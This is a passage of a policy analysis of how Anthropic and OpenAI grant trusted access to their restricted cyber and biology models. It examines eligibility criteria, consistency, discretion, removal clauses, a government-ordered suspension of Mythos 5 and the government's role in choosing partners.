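OpenAI can meet its duty to inform customers of a change by editing a web page, while customers must tell OpenAI immediately and in writing if any answer on their form becomes inaccurate. If OpenAI began requiring every user to pass a background check, for example, a university lab in the middle of a vaccine project would have to comply or stop using the program, and it might not learn of the change until someone reopened the form it had filled in months before.

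The clause's one real protection is that changes apply only to the future, so OpenAI cannot announce a rule in June and treat what a lab did in May as a violation. King Rex, in Fuller's story, failed partly because he made retroactive rules. Such clauses are common in online services, and OpenAI has reason to want one because it may need to close a dangerous gap quickly. It could still promise thirty days' notice by email for every change that isn't urgent.

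Under a separate clause, OpenAI can protect its services or business by making continued access depend on new documents or new limits, or by suspending a customer without a refund. One customer's conditions can therefore change suddenly even if the general terms stay the same.

Anthropic has changed its statement about when it may narrow or withdraw a grant. In the approval email of September 2, it reserved the right to revoke or narrow access if a member's activity fell outside the approved uses. The October page said only that Anthropic "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" and gave no grounds. In December, Anthropic tied withdrawal to activity that violates its policies, but added that it could act at any time and in its sole discretion. For a member who follows the rules, the December wording is better than October's. It is hard to say whether it is better than September's, because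 Anthropic's policies cover much more than one member's approved uses and Anthropic can revise them.

### The suspension of Mythos 5

The largest disruption to existing members came from the US government. On June 12, three days after Glasswing partners gained access to Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control order, effective immediately, covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

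Members therefore had no notice. They also got little explanation, because the government did not specify its security concern in its letter. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a Glasswing partner had misused Mythos or failed to meet a requirement. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners presumably still had Mythos Preview, which would have limited the damage to their work.

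Access returned in stages under a new criterion. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them on June 26 as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and DW put their number at more than 100. GovConWire, citing The Epoch Times, reported that the Commerce Department did not say how many organizations would get access or how it had identified them. On the publicity scale used earlier, this selection rates as "purpose stated", the same level as Anthropic's choice of its first partners in April.

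The new criterion also made the employer's nationality matter instead of the employee's. Foreign employees of the approved organizations could use Mythos 5 again, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model again after two weeks, while an American engineer at a French power company still could not, even if Anthropic had vetted both employers in the same way.

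The government lifted the controls on June 30, but Anthropic was still working with officials that day to restore Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners. On July 1, Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this included every partner.

The June 12 order tightened access without notice, with almost no stated reason and no protection for people who already had access. If officials believed attackers could get past Fable's safeguards, they could argue that they had to act quickly. That argument is weaker for cutting off Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to organizations it had vetted. Anthropic objected that the power to block a model should come with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An applicant refused access without explanation could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of process.

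If Anthropic had known each approved user's nationality, it could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for the Americans among them. But it would have had to collect that information from every partner in advance, and those records would make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality next time.

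## Whether like applicants are treated alike

When the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 in June, nationality was part of its rule, so it could treat an American power company and a French one differently and still say it had applied the rule evenly. Under Anthropic's own criteria, the two companies might have been alike.

Consistency means treating applicants alike when they are alike under the stated criteria. It differs from equality of outcome, which would mean that large and small firms, or American and foreign ones, are admitted at similar rates. A developer that admits every firm with a CREST accreditation and nobody else is consistent, but it will admit mostly established companies because new firms rarely have the accreditation. Equal outcomes can also hide inconsistent decisions, as when a developer approves half its large applicants and half its small ones but its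 reviewers decide each case arbitrarily.

Better reviewing will help if reviewers are ignoring the rule. But if the rule itself favors big firms, careful reviewers will only apply it more exactly, so the developer has to change the rule or justify it.

Vague criteria make inconsistency hard to prove. People outside OpenAI can check whether two firms both hold a CVE credit, but they can't tell whether the firms are alike in their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI could therefore treat the firms differently without visibly breaking its own rule.

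### Reported decisions

With no approval rates on either company's program pages, most of the evidence comes from applicants.

Most accounts of Anthropic's program are positive. AppSec Santa, a single-author research practice, applied in May after Claude refused to help analyze a worm that attacks AI coding tools. The application, submitted at noon, cited published research on the worm and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes an application from a private account in September. Van de Meer, a German blogger who warns people when he finds their devices exposed on the internet, showed a photo ID, answered questions about his work and pointed to his blog and public profiles. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) reports a wait of a few days in April.

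So small applicants could clearly get in under the program's original rules. AppSec Santa guesses that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organization, and van de Meer advises applicants to cite evidence that anyone can check. They may be right, but people who write about their admission already publish, so their accounts would look much the same even if Anthropic gave published work no weight. Fintable's approval email doesn't settle the matter, since Anthropic wrote only that it had reviewed "the details of your submission". All of these approvals came before Anthropic created Red Team Access, with its longer list of evidence, in October.

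OpenAI's record looks much worse, but the reports about it come largely from its support forum, where people go when something has failed. Comparing them with blog posts by satisfied Anthropic users would therefore mostly reflect where people choose to post.

The forum contains a nearly matched pair of applicants. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual, for personal research. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system then reported that it could not verify them or that their account was ineligible. A coworker on the same team was approved after a few tries on different devices. Anthropic had admitted the researcher to its program immediately.

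Two colleagues in similar jobs got opposite results, which could mean that OpenAI treated them inconsistently. However, the researcher whose application failed had first applied through the organization route by mistake and suspected that this had caused the failure. The two accounts might also have differed in ways unknown to either colleague. If the cause was a software fault, OpenAI treated like applicants differently for a reason unrelated to its criteria, but not out of favoritism.

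The August errors also allow a comparison between one person's two applications. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user who failed the new check reported using the same account, email address and subscription throughout. This removes most of the differences that weaken a comparison between two people, but the rule may have changed between the two decisions. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, citing TechCrunch, reports that five researchers said they had lost access.

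The closest thing to a published error rate is Anthropic's July statement, since removed, that it would "occasionally" turn down eligible applicants by mistake. "Occasionally" could mean one application in 20 or one in 500. Even random errors make a program inconsistent, because some qualified applicants are rejected while others are accepted. Errors make it biased only if they affect one group more often than others, which could happen if reviewers misjudge small firms more often because their names are less familiar.

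### Lobbying for Mythos

Before October, an organization could get direct access to a Mythos model for security work only if Anthropic chose it for Glasswing. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for Mythos Preview. The report doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Anthropic had just added about 150 members, but it might have chosen the same ones without the lobbying.

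Lobbying still makes decisions less consistent, because not every applicant can do it. A large bank can ask its account manager or a board member to make its case. A small company that makes control software for water plants may be just as critical but know nobody at Anthropic. If reviewers hear from only one of them, the two get different results even though everyone applies the criterion honestly.

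*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes a related criticism. Anthropic was deciding on its own which critical infrastructure to defend first, and when it missed something, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. The essay argues that a company with limited staff will overlook things. It does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and it treats the company's caution as a sign of seriousness.

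OpenAI presented its program as a way to avoid such choices. In April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. But OpenAI also had to choose whom to admit first, and it initially gave the more permissive model only to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI would initially offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, but while the restriction lasted, the company could not guarantee equal treatment even to customers it considered identical.

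Anthropic's application form has reduced the need for lobbying, but customers with an account team still have an extra way to get help. Anthropic suggests that a company approved under the wrong account apply again or ask its account team for help, and a two-person firm that pays by credit card probably doesn't have one.

### Acceptance as a credential

At least a dozen security vendors have announced that they belong to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, including Vicarius (2026), Cycode, Cantina, Reclaim Security, Tamnoon and NopSec. TechIntelPro's *MIND Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as First DLP Firm* (2026) carried a press release in which MIND, which sells software that prevents data leaks, called being the first data security company in the program a "distinction".

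Some vendors tell buyers to treat membership as evidence of quality. Münch, in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, called membership "a different kind of credential" from a marketing claim and said Mondoo's research had met "a serious, independently assessed bar". *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* described the vetting as "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge".

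Before approving an applicant, Anthropic checks who it is and what it plans to do. Its review of AppSec Santa took less than four hours, which may be enough time to confirm that a researcher is genuine but is hardly enough to assess how a security company runs. Approval for internal use also doesn't cover a vendor's products. Mondoo acknowledges that its customers deal with its platform and never with the underlying model.

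Buyers may treat approval as a credential, in which case delays can cost applicants money. Suppose two equally good testing firms apply for Red Team Access three weeks apart and bid for the same contract. The first can mention its approval in the bid, while the second is still in a queue that currently runs past Anthropic's two-week target. The buyer cannot tell whether the second firm is waiting, never applied or was refused. A firm that Anthropic turned down by mistake would lose access to the model and perhaps the contract as well.

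The credential also means different things depending on when a firm received it. MIND and Vicarius announced their membership in May and June, when the looser original rules applied. A firm that gets Red Team Access today has to meet much stricter rules, yet all three can advertise that they are "in the program". Anthropic could fix this with a voluntary directory that shows each member's tier and approval date and explains what approval does not certify. Since these vendors have already announced their membership, listing them would give attackers almost no new information.

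### Requirements that fall unevenly

People without trusted access can do much less cyber work with frontier models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. A requirement that looks minor on an application form can therefore matter a great deal to applicants who fail it.

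**Paid plans.** Anthropic charges nothing for the program itself but does not offer it on the free plan. Charging for accounts makes it expensive to create hundreds of fake ones, though the photo ID check probably stops more impostors. Anthropic has a better reason for limiting Red Team Access to Enterprise and API accounts, because a grant on its Team plan applies to every user and a company could not restrict exploit development to its testers. Small firms can meet this requirement by opening an API account and paying for what they use. Students and volunteers bear more of the cost, particularly because subscribers to Pro, a plan for individuals, have to buy usage credits to run Mythos at all. OpenAI's individual applicants have to pay for a security key as well as their subscription.

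An offensive security certificate shows that an outside examiner has tested someone's skills, and a reviewer can confirm it in a directory. It is weak evidence of the person's honesty. Requiring certificates mainly burdens small testing firms without an accreditation or a CVE credit. These firms need two certified testers, so a firm with one employee cannot meet the requirement, however good that employee is.

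A large company's in-house team can prove its skill more easily, because it can submit a redacted internal report instead of certificates. The difference is partly justified, since an employer that lets a team attack its systems is in effect vouching for that team. But if two testers have the same skills and no certificates, one who works for a bank could qualify while one who owns a small firm could not.

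The requirement that a firm has been registered for a year also applies only to small firms without stronger proof. It stops criminals from applying through a newly registered company, although they can buy one that someone else registered years ago. It also disadvantages new firms, including those whose founders have decades of experience. Founders can't meet this requirement sooner by working harder, as they could with a certificate, so the alternative of a CVE credit matters a lot.

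The case for limiting individuals to Anthropic's Defense Access, as in biology, is that an organization can supervise its staff. The limit denies independent researchers access to exploit development. But eligibility depends more on legal form than on skill or supervision. Like the biologist with a one-person company, a bug hunter who forms a firm and earns a CVE credit in its name appears to meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access, provided they can also attest to the security controls.

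OpenAI mentions exceptions for some individuals with Daybreak Red, a clearer case of people in the same category being treated differently. Because OpenAI does not explain the exceptions, an excluded individual cannot argue that their own case is just as good.

Eligibility can depend on the customer's choice of cloud provider. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, can join Anthropic's program only if they have an exemption from its data retention rules. This is because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't support yet. The reason is sound, but it has nothing to do with how trustworthy the customer is. Two identical hospitals could get different answers because one bought its AI through Amazon and the other through Google. The first could open an account directly with Anthropic, but it would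 need another contract and another security review.

Both companies offer credits that ease some of these costs. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through a grant program whose first recipients included the security companies Socket and Semgrep. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, beginning with a few large grants. The credits pay for model use, but applicants can't spend them on a certificate or use them to meet the one-year minimum age for companies, so they mostly help applicants who already qualify.

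### Matched applications

Researchers often test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers pairs of fictitious résumés that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name. If one version gets more replies, that detail must be the cause. This method would not work on trusted access programs, because applicants have to prove their identity, and organizations applying to OpenAI have also had to attest that their answers are true.

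A trade association could instead collect applications and decisions from real applicants, since Anthropic lets them download a copy of their application. It could then pair each large firm with a small one that applied for the same tier in the same month and offered the same kind of evidence. Only pairs in which one firm was accepted and the other rejected would provide evidence about favoritism. Suppose that only the large firm was accepted in 15 of 50 pairs, and only the small firm in 4. If size made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

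The main weakness of this design is that firms would volunteer. Small firms that felt mistreated might be keener to take part than small firms that got access easily, which would exaggerate the gap. The association could avoid much of this bias by recruiting firms before they apply.

### Approval rates: a hypothetical example

If a developer published its approval rates by group, outsiders could use a simpler test and compare those rates. Suppose 100 large firms and 100 small firms apply for the same tier, and the developer approves 60 of the large firms and 45 of the small ones. The approval rates differ by 15 percentage points.

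Some of that difference could be luck. To judge how much, assume that size makes no difference and combine the groups, which gives 105 approvals out of 200, or 52.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such groups would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

Dividing the observed gap of 0.15 by its standard error of 0.071 gives a z-score of about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Most researchers would call this statistically significant, but the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29 percentage points. With only 20 firms in each group, the same percentages would give a z-score of about 0.9, too low to support a conclusion.

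Even the larger sample is not enough to show bias, because the firms may have supplied different evidence. For example, 60 of the large firms but only 30 of the small ones might have had an independent credential, such as an accreditation.

| | Large firms approved | Small firms approved |
|---|---|---|
| With a credential | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Without a credential | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
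| All applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

In this version, the developer treats large and small firms identically once it knows whether they have a credential. The entire gap exists because more large firms have one.

The same totals could also hide inconsistency. Suppose instead that 50 large firms and 50 small firms had a credential, and that the developer approved 45 of those large firms but only 35 of those small ones. Firms that are alike under the stated criterion would then have approval rates of 90% and 70%, a difference with a z-score of 2.5. The developer would need to explain that difference, although the large firms might still have described their work better or had stronger security controls.

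A developer that applies its rule consistently may still have to defend the rule. Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's was a warning sign, and the employer could have to show that its test predicted job performance. In this example, the small firms' rate is three-quarters of the large firms' rate, which is below that threshold. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, not company size, but the same reasoning applies. A developer whose credential requirement keeps out most small firms should be able to show that firms with the credential misuse models less often, or at least handle them more safely.

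### The missing figures

To run this test on a real program, an outsider would need the number of applications, approvals, refusals and pending cases for each tier, broken down by the applicant's size, country and type of evidence. Without the pending cases, a developer could leave difficult applications undecided and report a flattering approval rate.

OpenAI could also compare existing customers with newcomers to show whether customers have an advantage. It has already asked organizations, on its application form, about their relationship with the company.

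Publishing reasons for refusal would help too. A developer could group them into a few broad categories, such as "could not confirm identity" or "security controls missing", without revealing how it detects fraud. If small firms mostly failed on missing controls, they would know what to fix. If reviewers used a catch-all category much more often for small firms than for large ones, that would justify a closer look.

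Developers can test for consistency in a way outsiders can't, by giving the same application to two reviewers who do not see each other's decisions. Reviewers who each approved half of all applications at random would agree about half the time, so a developer would need a much higher agreement rate to show that they were following its rule. Anthropic could also report how often it approves applicants on a second attempt when neither their evidence nor the criteria have changed, which would give some idea of how often "occasionally" is.

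## How much is left to the developer's judgment

The published criteria often don't settle whether to accept an application, so two reviewers can disagree about it without either breaking a rule. Discretion is the decision-maker's freedom to admit, refuse or remove someone when the criteria don't settle the case. Any program that judges applicants individually needs some discretion, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve much more than they need for weighing evidence.

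### Weighing, refusing and removing

Reviewers use judgment to decide whether an applicant meets a criterion. Anthropic accepts a "recent" CVE credit, for example, so a reviewer has to decide whether an 18-month-old credit is recent. No developer can eliminate this kind of judgment, but the criterion limits it to a particular question, and an applicant who disagrees can dispute the answer.

A developer has much more freedom if it can refuse someone who meets every criterion. Anthropic keeps this freedom by warning that matching its list does not guarantee approval. OpenAI similarly warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from June, that approval "is not automatic". An applicant refused on this basis cannot show that the developer made a mistake, however good their evidence. Developers can also make exceptions in an applicant's favor, as OpenAI apparently did for the few individuals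 who have Daybreak Red.

Removing a member usually does more damage than refusing an applicant, because the member may have built tools around the model or promised work to clients. But removal doesn't have to involve judgment. For example, Anthropic automatically cuts off organizations that exceed their user cap.

A developer can keep its criteria secret and still leave its staff little discretion. OpenAI doesn't explain its "suitability checks" for Daybreak, but its staff might carry them out using a detailed internal manual that leaves them almost no freedom. Applicants cannot tell whether such a manual exists. If it does, OpenAI could make its decisions more predictable by publishing parts of it; otherwise, OpenAI would first have to decide on its rules.

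### The removal clauses

In its biology terms, OpenAI reserves the right to take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". The terms attached to its cyber application form in August contained the same clause.

The words "deems necessary" make OpenAI's own opinion the test, so a customer could not defeat a suspension just by showing that it was unnecessary. The words "or its business" matter more, because they allow OpenAI to act for commercial reasons. OpenAI could arguably suspend a biotech company that began selling a rival to OpenAI's biology models, even if the company had followed every safety rule. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts. That duty might prevent OpenAI from using the clause dishonestly, but the customer would probably have to sue to find out.

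OpenAI's cyber terms separately prohibited credential theft, unauthorized access and assistance to sanctioned entities, among other things, so OpenAI doesn't need the broad sole-discretion clause to deal with misuse. The clause therefore matters most to customers who have done nothing wrong. The cyber terms also removed the usual limits on a customer's liability, so customers took on more financial risk than under an ordinary contract, while OpenAI could end their access without a refund.

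Anthropic also uses the phrase "sole discretion" in its December description of the Cyber Verification Program, but adds the condition "if we see activity that violates our policies". Some of those policies are specific. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data or devices.

| | OpenAI's biology terms | Anthropic's cyber page, December |
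|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Whatever OpenAI considers necessary to protect its services or business | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies |
| Who decides whether the grounds exist | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Milder measures | New documents, requirements or limits | Review or narrower access |
| Refund | None | Not mentioned |
| Reasons or appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's wording protects members better, since a member who follows the rules can use it to argue against removal. However, the wording comes from a help page, and applicants also accept separate program terms, which could give Anthropic broader powers.

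Broad removal powers could also discourage criticism. People with trusted access are well placed to find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, but a researcher whose income depends on that access might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the developer. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has used its clause to punish a critic, but the wording does not rule it out.

### The case for discretion

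One argument for discretion is that applicants can game published criteria. A criminal who learns that Anthropic accepts CVE credits could find a trivial flaw in an obscure program and report it properly. The credit would be genuine but would show little about the person's intentions. A reviewer free to consider the whole application might notice that the applicant's firm has no clients.

Developers can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that is much harder for an impostor to get than for an honest firm. For example, a working firm can get a client reference with one email, but an impostor has to find someone willing to lie. Vague criteria can also be gamed, because a fluent liar may describe their work better than an honest engineer who writes badly.

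Applicants can also forge or borrow credentials. Anthropic makes this harder by checking that the name on the evidence matches the applicant's. In the two higher tiers, an organization can later add only members of the team it named in its application. A criminal could still buy an accredited firm, but a reviewer would also miss that without checking who owns the firm, and Anthropic could include an ownership check in its published process.

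The strongest argument for leaving some decisions to the developer's judgment is that new threats appear faster than anyone can write rules. A spyware company might buy a respected testing firm the day after that firm's application arrives. A developer therefore needs some power to refuse an applicant who meets all the criteria. It could use that power only when it has specific evidence of a danger the criteria do not cover, and record each use. If the same danger kept appearing, it could add a criterion. Anthropic's October warning about military and police contractors was a published consideration of this kind.

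Some reasons for refusing an applicant are hard to disclose. A developer might refuse because of a tip from an intelligence agency, or because the application came from a device linked to earlier fraud. Explaining the refusal could expose the source or teach a fraudster what to change. That justifies keeping detection methods private, but not the criteria. The developer can still tell an applicant privately, for example, that it could not confirm who owns the applicant's company. If that would reveal too much, an independent reviewer could examine the full file.

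Discretion can also help honest applicants. A self-taught tester with 20 years of experience and no certificates would fail a rigid checklist, but a sensible reviewer might admit them. To allow this, a developer only needs the freedom to overlook missing paperwork, not the freedom to turn away people whose paperwork is complete.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of the choice, Louis Kaplow argues that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while the content of a standard becomes clear only when someone applies it afterward.

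Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules therefore make more sense when a developer expects many applications. Suppose a developer spends $300,000 working out a precise rule and $20 applying it to each applicant, while reviewing an applicant under a vague standard costs $200. The rule becomes cheaper after about 1,700 applications. With 10,000 applicants, the rule costs $500,000 and the standard costs $2 million. With only 100 applicants, the standard is cheaper by about $280,000.

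These invented figures suggest why a developer might write detailed criteria for a large program but review individually the few dozen applicants for its most dangerous model. The case for rules is weaker when models improve quickly. On the same figures, a developer that had to rewrite its criteria for every new model would need about 1,700 applications between releases to justify the work.

Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A testing firm that reads Anthropic's list can replace its login system and arrange background checks before it applies, and those steps improve its security even if Anthropic turns it down. OpenAI's "risk considerations" give a firm much less guidance about what to improve. If OpenAI applies a precise rule in secret, it saves time on decisions but loses most of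 the benefit of firms preparing in advance.

Kaplow also distinguished the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. A simple rule, such as "only accredited firms may join", would shut out many good testers. A developer could fix this by giving reviewers more freedom or by writing a more detailed rule, as Anthropic did when it listed several kinds of evidence for testing firms and an alternative set for smaller ones. So the unfairness of a crude rule is a weaker argument for discretion than it first appears.

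### A hypothetical with 10,000 applicants

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them are attackers. The developer can admit everyone who satisfies a published rule, or have reviewers judge each case. The rule admits 95% of the honest applicants and 10 attackers, while the reviewers admit 70% of the honest applicants and 4 attackers.

| | Published rule | Case-by-case review |
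|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants admitted | 9,481 | 6,986 |
| Honest applicants refused | 499 | 2,994 |
| Attackers admitted | 10 | 4 |
| Attackers refused | 10 | 16 |

Case-by-case review stops 6 more attackers and refuses 2,495 more honest applicants, or about 416 for each extra attacker it stops. It is therefore better only if the harm an admitted attacker does is more than about 416 times the good an average honest user does.

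If access is worth $10,000 to each honest user, review loses about $25 million of benefits compared with the rule. Review is better only if the expected harm per attacker exceeds about $4.2 million. If each attacker would cause $1 million of damage, review prevents $6 million of harm, so the rule is better. If each would cause $50 million, review prevents $300 million and is clearly better. If each attacker has only a one-in-ten chance of causing that $50 million, the expected harm is $5 million per attacker, and review is slightly better.

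A developer should count only the harm and benefit that access adds. An attacker who could do the same damage with a freely available model does no additional harm by getting access, and honest users who can do most of their work with the public model lose little if the developer refuses them.

How much to leave to the developer's judgment depends on the tier of access. For malware analysis and incident response, the likely harm per attacker is fairly low and many people benefit, which favors a published rule. Access that could help someone design a pathogen might justify case-by-case review, even if the review turned away thousands of honest biologists. A developer can still publish the factors its reviewers consider, so case-by-case review is not a reason for secrecy.

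The example also assumes that reviewers catch attackers whom the rule would miss. If persuasive liars got past reviewers as often as attackers got past the rule, the developer would refuse those extra honest users without keeping out any more attackers. Developers cannot easily measure how many attackers reviewers miss, because they may never learn that an attacker got in.

### The security clearance comparison

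The US government faces a similar problem when it decides who may see classified information, and it publishes its criteria even though a bad decision can cost lives, spies have strong reasons to lie, and some of the evidence is secret.

The guidelines in force since June 2017 cover 13 areas, including foreign influence, personal finances, drug use and misuse of information technology. For each area, they explain the concern and list facts that make it more or less serious. Large unpaid debts count against an applicant, for instance, because someone who needs money may be tempted to sell secrets. But debts caused by a layoff or a medical emergency count less if the person has dealt with them responsibly.

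Under the guidelines, officials consider the whole person and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. This leaves them a great deal of judgment, but the guidelines still give applicants a list of likely problems and a fair idea of what would help.

Publishing the guidelines helps applicants prepare, including dishonest ones. But investigators also check records and interview people who know the applicant, and these sources are harder to manipulate than a form. AI developers could get some of the same protection by confirming evidence with whoever issued it.

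Under a 1995 executive order, people who are refused a clearance are also entitled to a written explanation as detailed as national security allows. They can reply, ask for the documents behind the decision and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The head of an agency can withhold one of these steps if it would reveal classified information, but that is an exception, and everyone else still gets an explanation.

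For contractors, the Defense Department publishes its judges' decisions in disputed cases, without the applicants' names. An applicant with tax debts can see how judges treated similar debts. A developer could likewise publish short, anonymous summaries of difficult applications to show applicants what a phrase like "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" means in practice.

The comparison with security clearances has limits. Clearance investigations can take months, and private companies have neither the government's databases nor its budget. Losing a clearance can also end someone's career, so clearance applicants have a stronger claim to a careful process than applicants for model access. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. The president granted the protections in the 1995 order anyway, and a developer could likewise promise reasons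 and appeals to applicants who have no right to access.

### Reasons and appeals

When reviewers have to give a reason for refusing an applicant, they must connect it to the criteria. That makes it harder to refuse someone on a hunch and helps the applicant find factual mistakes, such as a reviewer confusing two companies with similar names. An appeal adds a second person, who has less reason to defend the original decision because they didn't make it.

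Anthropic allows applicants to reapply, but the same reviewer might handle the new application. A developer could offer a basic appeal with fairly little work by giving each refused applicant a broad reason, such as "could not verify authorization to test", and having a different reviewer look at the case once. In an emergency, it could suspend a member immediately and review the decision afterward.

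Appeals would matter most in programs that rely heavily on judgment. In the hypothetical, case-by-case review refuses 3,010 applicants, 2,994 of them honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous. If half of those honest applicants appealed and half of the appeals succeeded, about 750 would get access. Suppose one attacker also won an appeal. Review with appeals would then refuse about 350 more honest applicants than the published rule for each additional attacker stopped, down from 416 without appeals.

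Those appeals would be worthwhile as long as the harm from one attacker was less than the benefit from 750 honest users, or about $7.5 million if the benefit is $10,000 per honest user. For more dangerous capabilities, the developer could limit appeals to factual errors. This would help applicants it had confused with someone else without giving persuasive attackers a second chance.

### Decisions shared with the US government

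Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so even a complete account of Anthropic's own criteria might not let applicants predict the result. Anthropic does not explain whether officials can veto an applicant or only give advice. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to increase the number of eligible organizations in the United States and abroad. This suggests that officials influence both individual decisions and which kinds of organizations can qualify.

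The government has good reasons to be involved. It may know that an ordinary-looking company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a developer would struggle to discover alone. It also has more experience than any AI company in judging threats to power grids and banks.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials a broader role. The June 2 executive order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Developers can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

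The order states that the purpose of this selection is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria. Elsewhere, it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. It does not explain how those organizations could qualify as trusted partners.

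The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The agency may have good reason to keep that test secret, since its details could reveal what the agency knows about attacks. That reason hardly applies to the criteria for judging whether a hospital or software company is a suitable partner.

Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished.

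According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, representatives of more than ten companies met officials on August 4 to review the framework, and the White House shared the details only with them. The group included Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models but also received early access to Anthropic's through Project Glasswing. If the framework includes criteria for choosing trusted partners, those two companies can read them and a smaller applicant cannot.

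*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made a similar point about AI developers. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. According to the Yicai article, five Democratic senators had also asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the order soon after its release. He argued in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the order's unclear criteria and the government's role in choosing partners give the executive branch "a great deal of discretion". He worried that officials could use it as a weapon against companies, but he did not cite a case in which they had.

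The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, so developers can formally decline to take part, though they may find it difficult in practice. The Yicai article reports that officials approved access to GPT-5.6 one applicant at a time in June, the same month the government used export controls against Anthropic. It also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argued that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk.

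Shared decisions also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a company doesn't get Specialized Access, Anthropic could say that it followed the government's advice, and officials could say that the decision was Anthropic's. The executive order gives applicants no rights they could enforce against the government. Anthropic could at least tell each applicant whether the objection came from its own reviewers or from officials, and the government could offer the same written explanation and appeal that it gives people who are denied a security clearance.

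## What the patterns show about safety and control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they restrict their strongest models to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. Critics suspect that the restrictions also protect the companies' own position. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, so they usually infer them from how its program works. They reason that a program meant for safety would publish criteria tied to the risk of misuse, keep them stable and apply them evenly. The existing programs often fall short of this, so their real purpose is probably control, meaning that a developer uses admission to protect its products, reward its customers or punish its critics.

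### From departures to motives

This reasoning assumes that a developer who cares about safety would run an orderly program, but one in a hurry might not. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it had a model it considered too dangerous to release and no admission process for it. Calling companies it already knew was a quick way to get flaws fixed, though it may also have had other effects.

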